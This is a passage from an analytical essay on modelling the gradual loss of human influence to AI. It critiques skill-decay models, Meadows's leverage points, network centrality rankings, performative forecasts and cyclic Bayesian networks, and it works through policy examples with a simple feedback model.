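| Drivers using GPS | A decline of about 30 per cent in spatial memory over three years | 0.01 per month |
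| Airline pilots using autopilot | 38 per cent failed basic tasks after about 20 years | 0.002 per month |

Each rate comes from a single figure, so the fit cannot fail. For example, simple decay at 4.7 per cent a session gives a loss of 17 per cent after four sessions. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates leave "zero degrees of freedom". Some of the figures also do not measure forgetting. The students were learning, so they may have learned less than the comparison group and forgotten nothing. The 30 per cent for drivers was inferred from a correlation, which measures how closely two things vary together, not the size of a decline.

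Park and colleagues report that the rates at which doctors and pilots lose skill differ by a factor of about 25, but that compares a rate per session with a rate per month. In the same unit, the doctors' rate is more than 40 times the pilots'. If people delegated everything, they would lose half their skill in about eight months at the doctors' rate and in about 29 years at the pilots', and a government would respond very differently to those two forecasts.

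Park and colleagues also tested the model against mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international school tests, in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022. With three adjustable parameters, it fits 102 scores well, and better than some simpler formulas after accounting for the number of parameters. However, they used internet adoption, taken from national statistics, as a stand-in for delegation, so the test covers only the effect of delegation on skill. It leaves out the return link, in which lower skill leads to more delegation, and the tipping point depends on that link. The period also ends before most pupils had used a chatbot.

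Their best-known result is that skill collapses when AI reaches about 85 per cent of human capability. The equations have no such threshold below 100 per cent. The 85 per cent figure comes from a simulation of many individuals, in which chance variations push people into the low-skill state. Changing the simulation's settings moves the threshold to between 82 and 92 per cent. Park and colleagues measure AI capability by dividing a model's scores on four tests by those of human experts, which puts GPT-4 at 86 per cent in March 2023. If that measure is right, AI has already passed the threshold, and the forgetting rates determine how soon the collapse should appear.

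The assumption that most needs checking is that people with almost no skill can hardly learn. Every generation starts out unable to read and learns anyway, because teachers, books and schools already exist. A model of permanent skill loss would therefore need a separate stock of teachers.

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) derives a similar tipping point in a different way. In its equations, AI assistance slows the growth of a person's ability whenever it replaces their own exploration. If their ability falls below a threshold, it declines to zero, even though a stable state of high ability still exists. The slowdown needs no special assumption, but the tipping point requires that learning speeds up disproportionately as ability grows. Evidence that AI slows learning would therefore not be evidence of a tipping point.

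In two other models, whether the outcome is good or bad depends on the parameters. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) describes a loop in which people contribute less original material, AI trains on poorer data, and people then learn from that AI. The system stays at an acceptable level if dependence is moderate and there is enough outside correction. Otherwise, it degenerates. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) allow AI to either strengthen or weaken people's reasoning, and state the conditions for each result. They call their model phenomenological, meaning it describes a pattern of behaviour without deriving it from processes in the brain.

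Equations can also leave out feedback that a diagram would show. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) calculates how much automation an economy can absorb before welfare falls too far, using fixed values for inequality and for the effect of automation on it. The paper acknowledges that these change together in practice, since automation lowers labour's share of income and inequality can cause political instability that limits further automation. It also acknowledges that the calculation could show acceptable welfare while the economy was shrinking because people could no longer afford to buy what it produced. Drawing these links as a causal loop diagram first would have shown that the fixed values should be variables within the feedback loops.

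### Which questions need numbers

A diagram is enough to show whether a loop has been left out, where two people's assumptions differ, or the direction of a policy's effect when every path from it has the same sign. A diagram was also enough to support the decision on Coyle's committee of doctors, because the committee was cheap, easy to reverse and sensible under almost any strengths of the influences involved.

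A diagram without numbers cannot show whether losses will die out or grow, where they will stop, how long that will take or whether a policy is strong enough. In the third case of the small model, suppose that people have lost 40 per cent of their influence and a new rule reduces a from 0.10 to 0.08. The tipping point moves from 33 to about 47 per cent, so people recover. If the government waits until they have lost half, the same rule fails, although the diagram is identical.

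Some of these questions need only a comparison. To know whether early losses will grow, an analyst has to find out whether a is larger than b, which may be possible without a good estimate of either. Locating a tipping point requires much more precision. If a is 0.12 rather than 0.10, the tipping point is at 20 per cent, so an analyst who cannot measure a to within 0.02 cannot tell whether a country at 30 per cent is safe. The analyst can still publish the value of a at which the answer changes, as with Nordhaus's break-even rate.

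Whether a loss can become permanent depends on the shape of the recovery curve, and there is almost no evidence on this. Researchers could start with small cases, such as offices, hospitals and newsrooms that stop using an AI system after one year or five because of a change of supplier, a court ruling or a fault. If those that relied on it longest take a little longer to regain their skills, the curve is shallow. If some never regain them, there may be a tipping point, and researchers could use the records to estimate where it lies.

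## Where to intervene in the loops

A leverage point is a place in a system where people expect a small change to have a large effect on its behaviour. A government that wants its citizens to keep their influence could tax AI firms, publish warnings earlier, reserve some decisions for people or change the goals of its economic policy. The best-known guide to choosing between such measures is a ranking by Donella Meadows, but it ranks types of measure, so a group with a finished map still has to work out which variables to act on.

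### Meadows's twelve places

Meadows improvised an early version of the ranking on a flip chart at a meeting about world trade. She published a list of nine places to intervene in 1997 and extended it to twelve in *Leverage Points* (1999). The table starts with the place she considered weakest.

| Rank | Place to intervene | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers | A tax rate or a safety standard |
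| 11 | Size of buffers | A reserve fund, such as the one Humayoon wants governments to build early |
| 10 | Physical stocks and flows | A road network, or the age structure of a population |
| 9 | Length of delays, compared with the speed of change | The years it takes to build a power station |
| 8 | Strength of balancing loops | Inspections that become stricter when accidents rise |
| 7 | Strength of reinforcing loops | The interest rate on savings |
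| 6 | Flow of information | Who gets to see pollution figures |
| 5 | Rules | Who may vote or own land |
| 4 | Power to change the system's structure | The freedom to found a new party or institution |
| 3 | Goals | Whether a firm aims to serve its customers or to control its market |
| 2 | Shared beliefs behind the goals | The belief that economic growth is always good |
| 1 | Ability to step outside such beliefs | Treating every world view as limited, including one's own |

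Meadows thought that people give nearly all their attention to numbers, such as tax rates, which rarely change how a system behaves. After a tax rate changes, the same people still pursue the same aims with the same information. Changing their goal has more effect because it changes how they use every tax and rule.

Meadows called the list tentative and allowed exceptions to its order. It rests on her experience and on anecdotes, such as a story she had heard about identical Dutch houses. Some had the electricity meter in the basement and others in the front hall, where residents saw it every day. Households with the meter in the hall used about 30 per cent less electricity. Because the story is second-hand, it illustrates the value of information but does not measure it.

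Meadows's main warning, which came from Forrester, was that people often know where a lever is but push it the wrong way. For example, she thought world leaders were right to see economic growth as a powerful lever but wrong to push for more of it. That example depends on Forrester's disputed world model. In another example, which depends less on that model, she expected faster information and payments in financial markets to cause wild price swings, because shortening a delay can make people overreact.

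A government could make this mistake with AI. If its laws lag behind the technology, it might let AI systems draft and update regulations, which Kulveit and colleagues expect such systems to do almost instantly. This would shorten the delay, but the state would also need its officials and legislators less, so citizens could lose influence faster.

### Five measures on the nine-variable map

The nine-variable map can be used to compare measures at different levels. The simplest is a tax on firms' AI revenue, with the proceeds paid to citizens. It slows the growth of AI owners' wealth in the lobbying loop, R2, and raises people's income share in the income loop, R1. But both loops keep running, and firms can now also lobby for a lower tax rate.

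A statistical office could shorten the delay by reporting each year how many public decisions no person has reviewed. Public opposition, which drives the balancing loop B1, would then start earlier. In an example from the small model of lost influence, a country that has lost 40 per cent recovers by lowering *a*, the rate at which losses lead to further losses, from 0.10 to 0.08, but only if the new rule takes effect within about 19 years. The rule comes too late if the losses take 15 years to become visible and parliament needs another 8 to act, but it works if annual reports reveal the losses after 5 years.

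Parliament could strengthen B1 by committing to vote on any use of AI in public services that 100,000 citizens challenge. Meadows stressed that a balancing loop needs to be strong compared with what it counteracts. A thermostat keeps a house warm in winter until someone opens all the windows. Similarly, if government offices introduce AI twice as fast, citizens have twice as many uses to examine in the same amount of time.

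A rule could require a person to make the decision whenever the state refuses a benefit, arrests someone or imposes a prison sentence. This would limit how far AI can replace officials, so the state would still need people who can refuse an order. The rule fails if an official approves 300 refusals a day without reading them. Meadows advised paying attention to who has power over the rules, and in this map, lobbyists have some of that power.

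Changing a goal affects all of these measures. Governments judge economic policy largely by output, which can keep growing while people lose their influence. A finance ministry could instead be required to show, with each budget, that people's share of income and their ability to reverse major decisions had not fallen. It would then have a reason to set the tax higher and to defend the rule on human decisions. Writing the goal into law would change little, though, if ministers still lost elections over slow growth.

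### The remedies Kulveit and colleagues propose

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They sort their own proposals into four groups, which act on different parts of the map:

| Group | Examples | Where it acts on the map | Meadows's levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring people's influence | AI's share of output, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, the complexity of laws | B1, by revealing losses sooner | Delays, information |
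| Limiting AI's influence | Compulsory human oversight, limits on what AI systems may own, progressive taxes on AI revenue | All four loops, through protective policy; taxes also act directly on R1 and R2 | Numbers, rules |
| Strengthening people's influence | Faster and more representative democratic procedures, laws that people can understand, AI delegates | R1 and the culture loop, R3, through political influence and coordination | Balancing loops, power to change the structure |
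| Aligning whole systems | Research on how an economy, culture and state full of AI could still serve people | No loop directly | Goals, shared beliefs |

Strengthening people's influence looks promising because R1 and R3 can also run in citizens' favour, and would then amplify whatever better democratic procedures gained.

The proposals do least about R2. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to analyse AI's part in lobbying, but none of their interventions limits lobbying. A cap on political spending by AI companies would weaken the arrow from lobbying to policy, though the companies would lobby against it. The cap might be worth adopting early because R2, unlike R1 and B1, contains no delay.

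The effect of limits on AI also depends on whether other countries adopt them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some do, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have the least influence.

Kulveit and colleagues come close to Meadows's ranking when they write that all other measures ultimately depend on a clearer idea of the aim. They argue that nobody yet has a convincing picture of a society that uses highly capable AI and leaves people with meaningful influence. Research on that question may take decades, while a government can introduce a tax next year, so it makes sense to use weaker measures to gain time.

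### Are numbers weak levers?

Results from the small model contradict the low ranking of numbers as places to intervene. Suppose people in a country have lost 35 per cent of their influence, and recovery weakens as losses grow. If *a* is 0.10, they eventually lose all their influence. Cutting *a* by 5 per cent, to 0.095, lets them regain all of it.

Meadows allowed for this, writing that numbers become strong levers when they move into a range that sets off something higher on her list. Here, *a* is the strength of a reinforcing loop, which is seventh on that list. The cut also matters only near the tipping point. With or without it, a country that has lost 45 per cent goes on to lose everything, and one that has lost 20 per cent recovers.

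An evaluation would probably miss the effect, because after ten years the country would be only about 1.4 percentage points better off than without the cut. Officials might reasonably conclude that the measure had failed and abolish it.

Simulations of real problems give mixed results. Schoenenberger and Tanase (2017), in *Controlling complex policy problems*, raised the normal rate of capital investment in Forrester's World2 model by 10 per cent. Population then swung up and down until it settled, instead of overshooting and declining. Seferidi, Guzman-Abello and colleagues (2025), in *Actions against the double burden of malnutrition in Peru*, varied each constant in their model by 10 per cent in both directions and found that the pattern of behaviour hardly changed. Both results are compatible with the small model, in which the effect of a number depends on how close the system is to a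 threshold.

The Peruvian study is also the closest thing to a test of Meadows's ranking. Peru has many overweight adults as well as children whose growth is stunted by poor nutrition, and different ministries deal with the two problems. In five workshops, 36 officials, health workers, academics, campaigners and mothers helped to draw a causal loop diagram, which the researchers turned into a simulation. Its one balancing loop was the food industry's lobbying against policies on overweight. The researchers then added measures in Meadows's order:

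1. Higher prices for ultra-processed food.
2. A shorter delay between political will and action.
3. Closer monitoring of overweight.
4. No ultra-processed food in food aid.
5. No role for industry in making policy.
6. A common goal of reducing every form of malnutrition.

Only the run with the common goal stopped the rise in overweight while keeping Peru on course to reduce stunting. This fits Meadows's view that goals are strong levers. But each run included all the measures from the runs before it, so the study doesn't show that the goal would have worked alone, or that prices would have done little if they had come last. The researchers also had to decide how to represent a change of goal in the equations.

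The division of responsibility may be the more useful lesson for AI. In the simulation, spending more on reducing overweight eventually slowed progress on stunting. Similarly, a labour ministry that protects incomes and a media regulator that protects culture might compete for the same staff and political attention, even though the map links the two problems.

### How AI changes the levers

Meadows ranked delays by their length relative to the speed of change, so a parliament that works at its usual pace becomes less effective when the technology speeds up. Kulveit and colleagues point out that training a person takes years, while a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. Suppose a law takes three years to pass. If AI's share of a benefits agency's decisions rises from 10 to 20 per cent in that time, the agency still has most of its experienced staff when the law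 takes effect, but if the share rises to 80 per cent, it may have too few people to comply.

Meadows thought it was often easier to slow the change than to shorten the delay. A government could let each agency raise the share of decisions made by AI by at most 5 percentage points a year. Parliament would then have time to react without working faster. Companies and countries that compete with one another would resist such a limit more than public agencies, which have fewer direct rivals.

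AI also weakens the people who would intervene. If AI does 70 per cent of an office's work, a strike by the staff stops only the other 30 per cent, and the employer saves the strikers' wages. Refusing to work for a harmful industry has less effect if the industry can use AI instead, and a boycott has less effect if consumers account for a smaller share of spending. Kulveit and colleagues expect all three kinds of pressure to weaken.

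Changes to rules and goals need broad support, and established interests fight them hardest, as *Towards a collaborative interdisciplinary systems approach to urban food system transformation* notes about interventions at deeper levels. Such changes would be easier to win now than later, like the rules that workers might win while firms still need their labour. But there is less evidence now that the changes are necessary, and a rule based on a wrong guess may be hard to remove.

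AI may also create new levers. An AI delegate could read every consultation document for a citizen who has no time to, which would help ordinary people more than companies that already employ lobbyists. The delegate would help less if it came from a company the citizen wanted to regulate.

### Ranking variables by their position

A group with 80 variables can't tell from Meadows's list which ones to act on. Many researchers have therefore borrowed centrality measures from the study of social networks. These score each variable by its position in the diagram. Crielaard, Quax and colleagues (2023), in *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams*, found 29 papers that did this, 22 of them published since 2021. The method is appealing because it needs no data or equations and always produces a ranking.

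One common measure, betweenness, counts how often a variable lies on the shortest path between two others. In the nine-variable map, each variable could lie between 56 ordered pairs of other variables. Protective policy scores highest, lying on the shortest path for 46 of these pairs, compared with 29 for AI substitution and 20 for citizens' political influence.

That result, like a count of arrows, depends on how finely the modeller divided the subject. If the modeller splits protective policy into rules about work and rules about culture, and lets political influence, lobbying and opposition affect both, the map has 72 pairs. Rules about work then score 36.5, the same as AI substitution, and rules about culture score 16.5 (the halves come from pairs with two equally short paths). The new map has no clear winner, although it describes the same society.

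Crielaard and colleagues found the same problem when they drew five defensible versions of a diagram about body weight and social norms. The variables' rankings changed between versions. In the original, the group's idea of a normal weight ranked above individual weight, which would favour a community campaign. Adding intermediate steps reversed the order, which would favour helping individuals with their diet. Only closeness, which measures how few steps separate a variable from the others, gave mostly consistent rankings, and only when it took the direction of the arrows into account. The researchers suspect this consistency was a coincidence.

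They also object that these measures ignore plus and minus signs. Reversing the doubtful sign in R3 changes the loop from reinforcing to balancing but leaves every betweenness score in the map unchanged. The measures also assume that an influence takes the shortest path, while in a causal loop diagram it spreads along every path and may return to where it started. Because the measures score variables one at a time, they cannot show whether two interventions would support each other or cancel out.

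Supporters have some evidence. *Quantifying a Systems Map* (McGlashan, Johnstone and colleagues, 2016) measured centrality in a diagram of childhood obesity and found known causes of obesity among the most central variables. However, people who draw a diagram tend to give more arrows to causes they already know about. *Systems Modeling of the Water-Energy-Food-Ecosystems Nexus* repeats the claim that network analysis can measure the strength of links, but its own analysis used an unweighted network, which contains no information about strength.

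Schoenenberger and Tanase used a different measure, control centrality, which estimates how much of a system someone could steer by acting on one variable alone. In World2, raising four of the highest-ranked variables by 10 per cent changed the course of population, while raising the four lowest-ranked changed nothing. This was an easy test, because each of the four lowest-ranked variables could steer at most one other variable out of 64. All the others scored between 0.38 and 0.44, and they did not test whether these small differences matter. They also acknowledge that the ranking does not show how a variable should change or by how much. *A Web-based Tool for Identifying Strategic Intervention Points in Complex Systems* (2016), which applies a similar method to fuzzy cognitive maps, reports the same limitation and adds that its results are sensitive to changes in the map.

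Tests outside simulations are rare. Crielaard and colleagues cite research on a criminal network in which removing a central person made the network stronger. A group that acted on the most central variable in a map of AI risk could see its intervention backfire in a similar way.

Some researchers now use centrality only to draw up a shortlist. For *‘It's about collaboration’*, a project on physical activity in Suffolk, the team calculated centrality scores, treated them cautiously because of Crielaard and colleagues' criticism, and then discussed possible interventions in a workshop. This lets people's knowledge inform the decision, though a variable with a low score may never be discussed.

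*Diagrams-to-Dynamics (D2D)* turns a causal loop diagram into a simulation without any data, once the user has labelled each variable as a stock, a flow, an intermediate variable or a constant. The simulation can test interventions while allowing for uncertainty about the missing numbers. Unlike centrality, it takes the signs of the arrows into account. For the nine-variable map, it could show whether a cap on lobbying helps under most assumptions or only a few. But that result would depend on the range of strengths the modeller considered plausible for each arrow, and nobody has measured the strength of most arrows in that map.

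## Whether emergent harms can be modelled at all

Some critics would not be satisfied even if researchers measured the strength of every arrow. They doubt that any model can represent harms that arise from a whole society's interaction with AI. Their points fit together into one argument:

1. Structural harms emerge from interactions among people, firms, states and AI systems, and are not evident in any one of these alone.
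2. Some of the harms will belong to categories that do not exist yet.
3. People react to a model once they know about it, which changes what it describes.
4. A model fixes its categories in advance.
5. Therefore no model captures structural harms.

The claims about emergence, new categories and people's reactions are all at least partly true. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "captures" means, because a model that leaves out a lot may still be good enough for some purposes.

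### Emergence that a simulation can reproduce

The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a pattern weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their interactions but nobody can work it out without simulating them step by step. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an example in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person in a crowd of 100 joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person who needed one other now needs two, the riot stops after the first person, although the crowd's average willingness to riot has barely changed.

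The same could happen with 100 firms that each replace their staff with AI once enough rivals have done so. No firm's rule specifies what the whole group will do, yet a short program that applies the rules can end with every firm replacing its staff or none doing so. A modeller might know only that each firm's threshold, the number of rivals that must act first, was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. If the modeller drew the thresholds at random many times, no firm would replace its staff in about 37 per cent of the runs, and all 100 would in about 3 per cent. The modeller could not predict what one particular group of firms would do, but would learn that their average willingness to replace staff is a poor guide to the outcome.

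Agent-based models simulate many individuals following rules. In the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, residents move if too few of their neighbours are like them, and segregated districts form even when everyone would accept a mixed district. Newer simulations replace the simple rules with language models. According to *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), AI agents in small simulations form relationships and develop shared conventions without central direction.

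A researcher can also use such a simulation to find out whether a harm appears only above a certain number of agents, or only when the agents decide one after another. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) points out that a classification of risks cannot show either. Companies can also miss emergent harms when they test their products one at a time. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, notes that several AI models could each stay below a risk threshold but exceed it together. She suggests simulating how models interact, but warns against relying on the results alone, because they may not carry over to the real world.

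Simulations of emergent social behaviour are still limited. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) simulates only 18 agents because the model has to update every pair. Eighteen agents form 153 pairs, while 1,000 would form almost 500,000. The simulated society has no punishments, no institutions for settling conflicts and no shocks such as scarcity. The agents may also be repeating social patterns from their training text, which the tests could not fully rule out. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) argues more generally that simulated emergence is not evidence about real causes until researchers have calibrated the simulation against observations.

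Some philosophers also describe strong emergence, in which even complete knowledge of the parts would not be enough to derive the whole. David Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case. Nobody has shown that a loss of political influence is strongly emergent, and it would matter little for causal loop mapping if it were. A causal loop diagram links quantities such as wages and political influence directly, without deriving them from the behaviour of individuals, just as World3 linked capital to output without simulating any factory.

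### What every model leaves out

The South African philosopher Paul Cilliers argued in *Complexity and Postmodernism* (1998) and later essays that nobody can compress a complex system without losing something. Small causes can have large effects, so a modeller cannot know in advance that an omitted detail is unimportant. Only a model as complex as the system would avoid this risk, and it would be no easier to understand. Granovetter's crowd example supports this argument, since the outcome depends on a difference in one person's threshold that any survey would miss.

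Cilliers accepted that people cannot do without simplification, but thought they should treat a model's boundary as a choice for which they are responsible. His argument applies equally to a history book or a minister's speech, so it gives no reason to prefer words to diagrams. Modellers can also test some omissions by adding a detail back and checking whether the result survives. The result of Granovetter's crowd model does not, while overshoot in World3 survived many parameter changes.

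Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that models of natural systems can't be verified. Verifying a model means establishing that it is true, which would require a closed system that nothing outside could disturb, and natural systems are always open. A match between a model and observations doesn't prove the model either, because a different model might match them equally well. Several World3 scenarios, for example, matched observations equally well until about 2020, although they lead to very different futures. Oreskes and her co-authors conclude that observations can confirm a model only partly, and that models are mainly useful for guiding people's thinking.

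Societies are at least as open as rivers and rock formations, so the argument applies to them too. Not all modellers accept it. Rykiel's *Testing ecological models* (1996) found that some considered validation essential, some considered it impossible, and others thought tests could only invalidate a model. The dispute is more about what people may claim for a model than about whether to build one. Oreskes herself later co-wrote *Models in the Geosciences* (Bokulich and Oreskes, 2017), which calls modelling indispensable in those sciences.

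### Harms that nobody has named

A modeller in 1800 would have had no variable for unemployment, a word that came into common use only late in the nineteenth century, when far more people depended on wages. AI may create harms that are just as hard to name today. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, compare assessing a modern AI system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They estimate likelihood and severity in wide bands instead of exact figures, and recommend a large safety margin for dangers nobody can foresee.

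*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) proposes classifying risks by the structure of the system that produces them, on the assumption that similar structures have similar emergent effects. If so, an assessor could recognise a danger from how people and AI agents are connected, even before the harm had a name. But the assumption is doubtful, because Granovetter's two crowds have the same structure and opposite outcomes, and the small model of lost influence leads to recovery or total loss depending on the strength of its causal links.

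Modellers can capture some harms they did not foresee by defining some variables by outcome instead of cause. For example, if a map includes "decisions that citizens can get reversed", any new practice that makes decisions harder to reverse will lower this variable, whatever the practice is called. Similarly, a modeller in 1800 who counted people with no livelihood would have detected the harm of unemployment, but missed its cause and probably its remedy.

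Outcome variables have their own difficulty, which *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) calls the formalism trap. The paper is about software meant to make fair decisions. No formula can settle what is fair, because fairness depends on procedure and context, and people disagree about what it means. Influence is similar. Two benefit claimants may receive the same correct payment, one from an official who heard her case and one from an AI system that nobody can question. A variable that counts correct payments does not capture this difference.

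The modeller could add a variable for the share of claimants who get a hearing. Someone may object that claimants have no influence if their hearings never change a decision. Choosing any one definition settles a question that some people want to keep open, so a group should keep the rival definitions on the map and check whether its conclusions depend on which one it uses.

Each version of a model fixes its categories in advance, but modellers can add variables later. They usually do so after a harm has become visible, which is soon enough if people can undo the harm. If a loss of influence could become permanent, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the revision may come too late.

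### People who read the model

The sociologist Robert Merton popularised the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in the 1940s. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) quotes a definition in which the prophecy begins as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior", and this behaviour makes the belief come true. For example, a healthy bank fails because its customers believe it is failing. A self-defeating prophecy prevents what it predicts. Jedlička's workers respond to what they believe automation means for them, so they could produce either kind of prophecy.

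Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts. In an example from *Performative Prediction* (2020), a bank charges a loan applicant more because it expects a default, and the higher interest makes a default more likely. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) offers a simple formula for outcomes that drift towards a forecast:

new chance = α × forecast + (1 − α) × original chance

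Here α measures how far publishing a forecast moves the actual chance towards it. Suppose the chance that a country's citizens will lose their influence is 20 per cent, and α is 0.5. If experts publish a forecast of 80 per cent and people lose heart, the chance rises to 50 per cent. The forecast is still too high, but by 30 percentage points instead of 60.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon found in the 1950s that a public forecast can change events and still come true, provided that the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Suppose people's chance of losing influence is 80 per cent after a forecast of zero, and falls by 6 points for every 10 points in the forecast because warnings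 lead them to organise. A forecast of 80 per cent would then be wrong because it cuts the chance to 32 per cent, but a forecast of 50 per cent would be right. Forecasters who started at 80 and kept updating their forecast to the resulting chance would publish 32, 61, 44 and 54, getting closer to 50 each time.

Suppose people organise against a harm only when its forecast probability passes 50 per cent, and that organising cuts the chance from 80 to 20 per cent. No public forecast could then be right. Other responses allow more than one right forecast. If any forecast above 50 per cent convinces people that resistance is pointless and makes the chance 80 per cent, while a lower forecast leaves it at 20, then forecasts of 20 and 80 would both come true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always find predictions that shape events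 and still match them, but cautions that such predictions are not always desirable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) likewise warns that a prediction can be stable because it confirms itself and still be bad. Choosing between the forecasts of 20 and 80 per cent would be a political decision, even if the forecasters called it technical.

Rival forecasts also make emergent harms harder to model. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2022) examines whether competition between predictive models could turn a stable market into a chaotic one.

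A modeller can include people's reactions to a forecast, for example as a variable for public concern, so these reactions do not make modelling impossible. But the modeller needs to know how strongly people respond. Election forecasters can learn this from many elections, but a society cannot go through gradual disempowerment repeatedly while researchers record its response to different warnings. Accuracy is also a poor test of these models, because if people act on a warning and prevent the harm, the forecast will look wrong.

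### What AI risk modellers concede

Recent proposals for calculating AI risk concentrate on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combines four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. If 200 attackers each make 10 attempts, 5 per cent of attempts succeed and each success costs $100,000, expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the success rate, expected damage rises to $20 million.

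Murray and colleagues acknowledge that easier success would probably attract more attackers, and that they do not yet measure this effect. If the number of attackers also doubled, the damage would be $40 million. Structural risk consists mostly of interactions like this one, and the method is not designed for such risks. They do not claim that it applies to diffuse risks that work through cascading effects over time, such as labour market disruption. The risks they consider suitable each have an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. Gradual disempowerment needs no attacker, and its harm has no agreed unit.

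Their scenarios also favour kinds of attack that have been common in the past. They argue that wholly new kinds will probably be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This argument is reasonable for one year, but it does not apply to changes that take decades.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose Bayesian networks for judging when a cyber threat from AI has become intolerable. They think the networks can give useful results with little data, but accept that the networks greatly simplify reality and that their structure, as well as their numbers, needs regular review. No objective data exist for validating a threshold for intolerable risk, so they suggest substitutes, such as checking whether the network would have predicted a new incident from earlier data alone. They also think that society, rather than statistics,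 should determine how much risk is intolerable.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, leaves labour displacement out of its scope. It describes most current models as snapshots that assume defenders do not adapt. These models also usually treat parameters as independent, although a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that could be related. Validation is the most serious difficulty, because checking a model's accuracy requires comparing it with the outcomes it is meant to prevent. The workshop's partial answer was to test pieces of a model, for instance by measuring how much an AI system improves the performance of novice hackers. Researchers could test individual causal links in a map of disempowerment in the same way.

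Other modellers accept that some risks will never have precise numbers. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues think rougher ratings of likelihood and impact, like those in the UK's National Risk Register, suit some risks. Kilian claims only that his index tracks the forces behind structural risk.

### Whether these models can hold loops

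Murray and colleagues use a standard Bayesian network, which has no loops. The attack scenarios in their companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), have no loops either.

Adding a feedback loop can make a model's probabilities inconsistent even when it has only two variables. Suppose experts think strong public opposition has a 70 per cent chance if AI substitution is high and 30 per cent if it is low. They also think high substitution has a 20 per cent chance if opposition is strong and 60 per cent if it is weak. These estimates describe an ordinary balancing loop if read as causal claims, but they contradict each other as probabilities for a single moment, as Gordon's estimates for plastics and government intervention did.

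Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Cycles in Bayesian Networks*, show that the conditional probability tables of a network with a loop may fit no joint probability distribution, exactly one, or infinitely many. The balancing loop above fits none. A reinforcing loop in which each variable always copies the other would fit infinitely many, since both could be high with any probability.

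Baier and colleagues warn that the usual remedy, copying the variables for successive years, may introduce an artificial order of events and lead to spurious results. They also study what happens when the copying continues forever, which always yields at least one answer, but the answer depends on where the modeller cuts the loop. With the numbers above, substitution is high in about 41 per cent of years and opposition is strong in about 47 per cent, wherever the cut falls. How often the two coincide depends on who moves first:

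| Assumed order | Years with high substitution and strong opposition |
|---|---|
| Substitution responds to last year's opposition, then opposition to this year's substitution | 29% |
| Both respond to last year | 19% |
| Opposition responds to last year's substitution, then substitution to this year's opposition | 9% |

The experts gave the same four probabilities in every case. A Bayesian network can represent a feedback loop if the delays are known, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that doing so greatly increases the number of parameters to estimate. The paper mentions agent-based models as an alternative. Stock-and-flow simulations can also represent loops, so the limits of current probabilistic models do not show that feedback cannot be modelled.

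### Comparing policies across many models

The workshop participants increasingly agreed that the field needs several models instead of one. Two models may disagree widely about the expected damage and still rank measures in the same order. One proposal is to average the models, giving more weight to those that predict better, as weather forecasters do. That requires a record of past predictions, which does not exist for structural risk.

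In *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), Steven Bankes distinguished models that combine known facts into a stand-in for the real system from exploratory models, which people run many times to see what follows from different assumptions. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes applied the idea to long-term policy in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They look for robust policies, which do reasonably well across many plausible models even if they are not the best in any.

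The small model of lost influence can illustrate this. Suppose people have lost 40 per cent of their influence, and analysts disagree about whether the rate at which losses cause further losses is 0.10 or 0.20, and whether recovery stays at 15 per cent a year or weakens as losses grow. One measure limits the use of AI and cuts the rate of further losses by a fifth. The other, a safeguard such as protected courts and elections, stops recovery from weakening. The table shows the share of influence people have lost in the long run.

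| Model | No measure | Limit on AI | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate 0.10, steady recovery | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rate 0.20, steady recovery | 25% | 6% | 25% |
| Rate 0.10, weakening recovery | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Rate 0.20, weakening recovery | 100% | 100% | 25% |

The limit does at least as well as the safeguard in three of the four models, but in the fourth, people lose everything under the limit. Lempert and his colleagues would compare the measures by regret, the gap between a measure's result and the best result available in the same model. The limit's largest regret is 75 points and the safeguard's is 19. A government that could not tell which model was right would have a good reason to choose the safeguard, without needing to predict the outcome.

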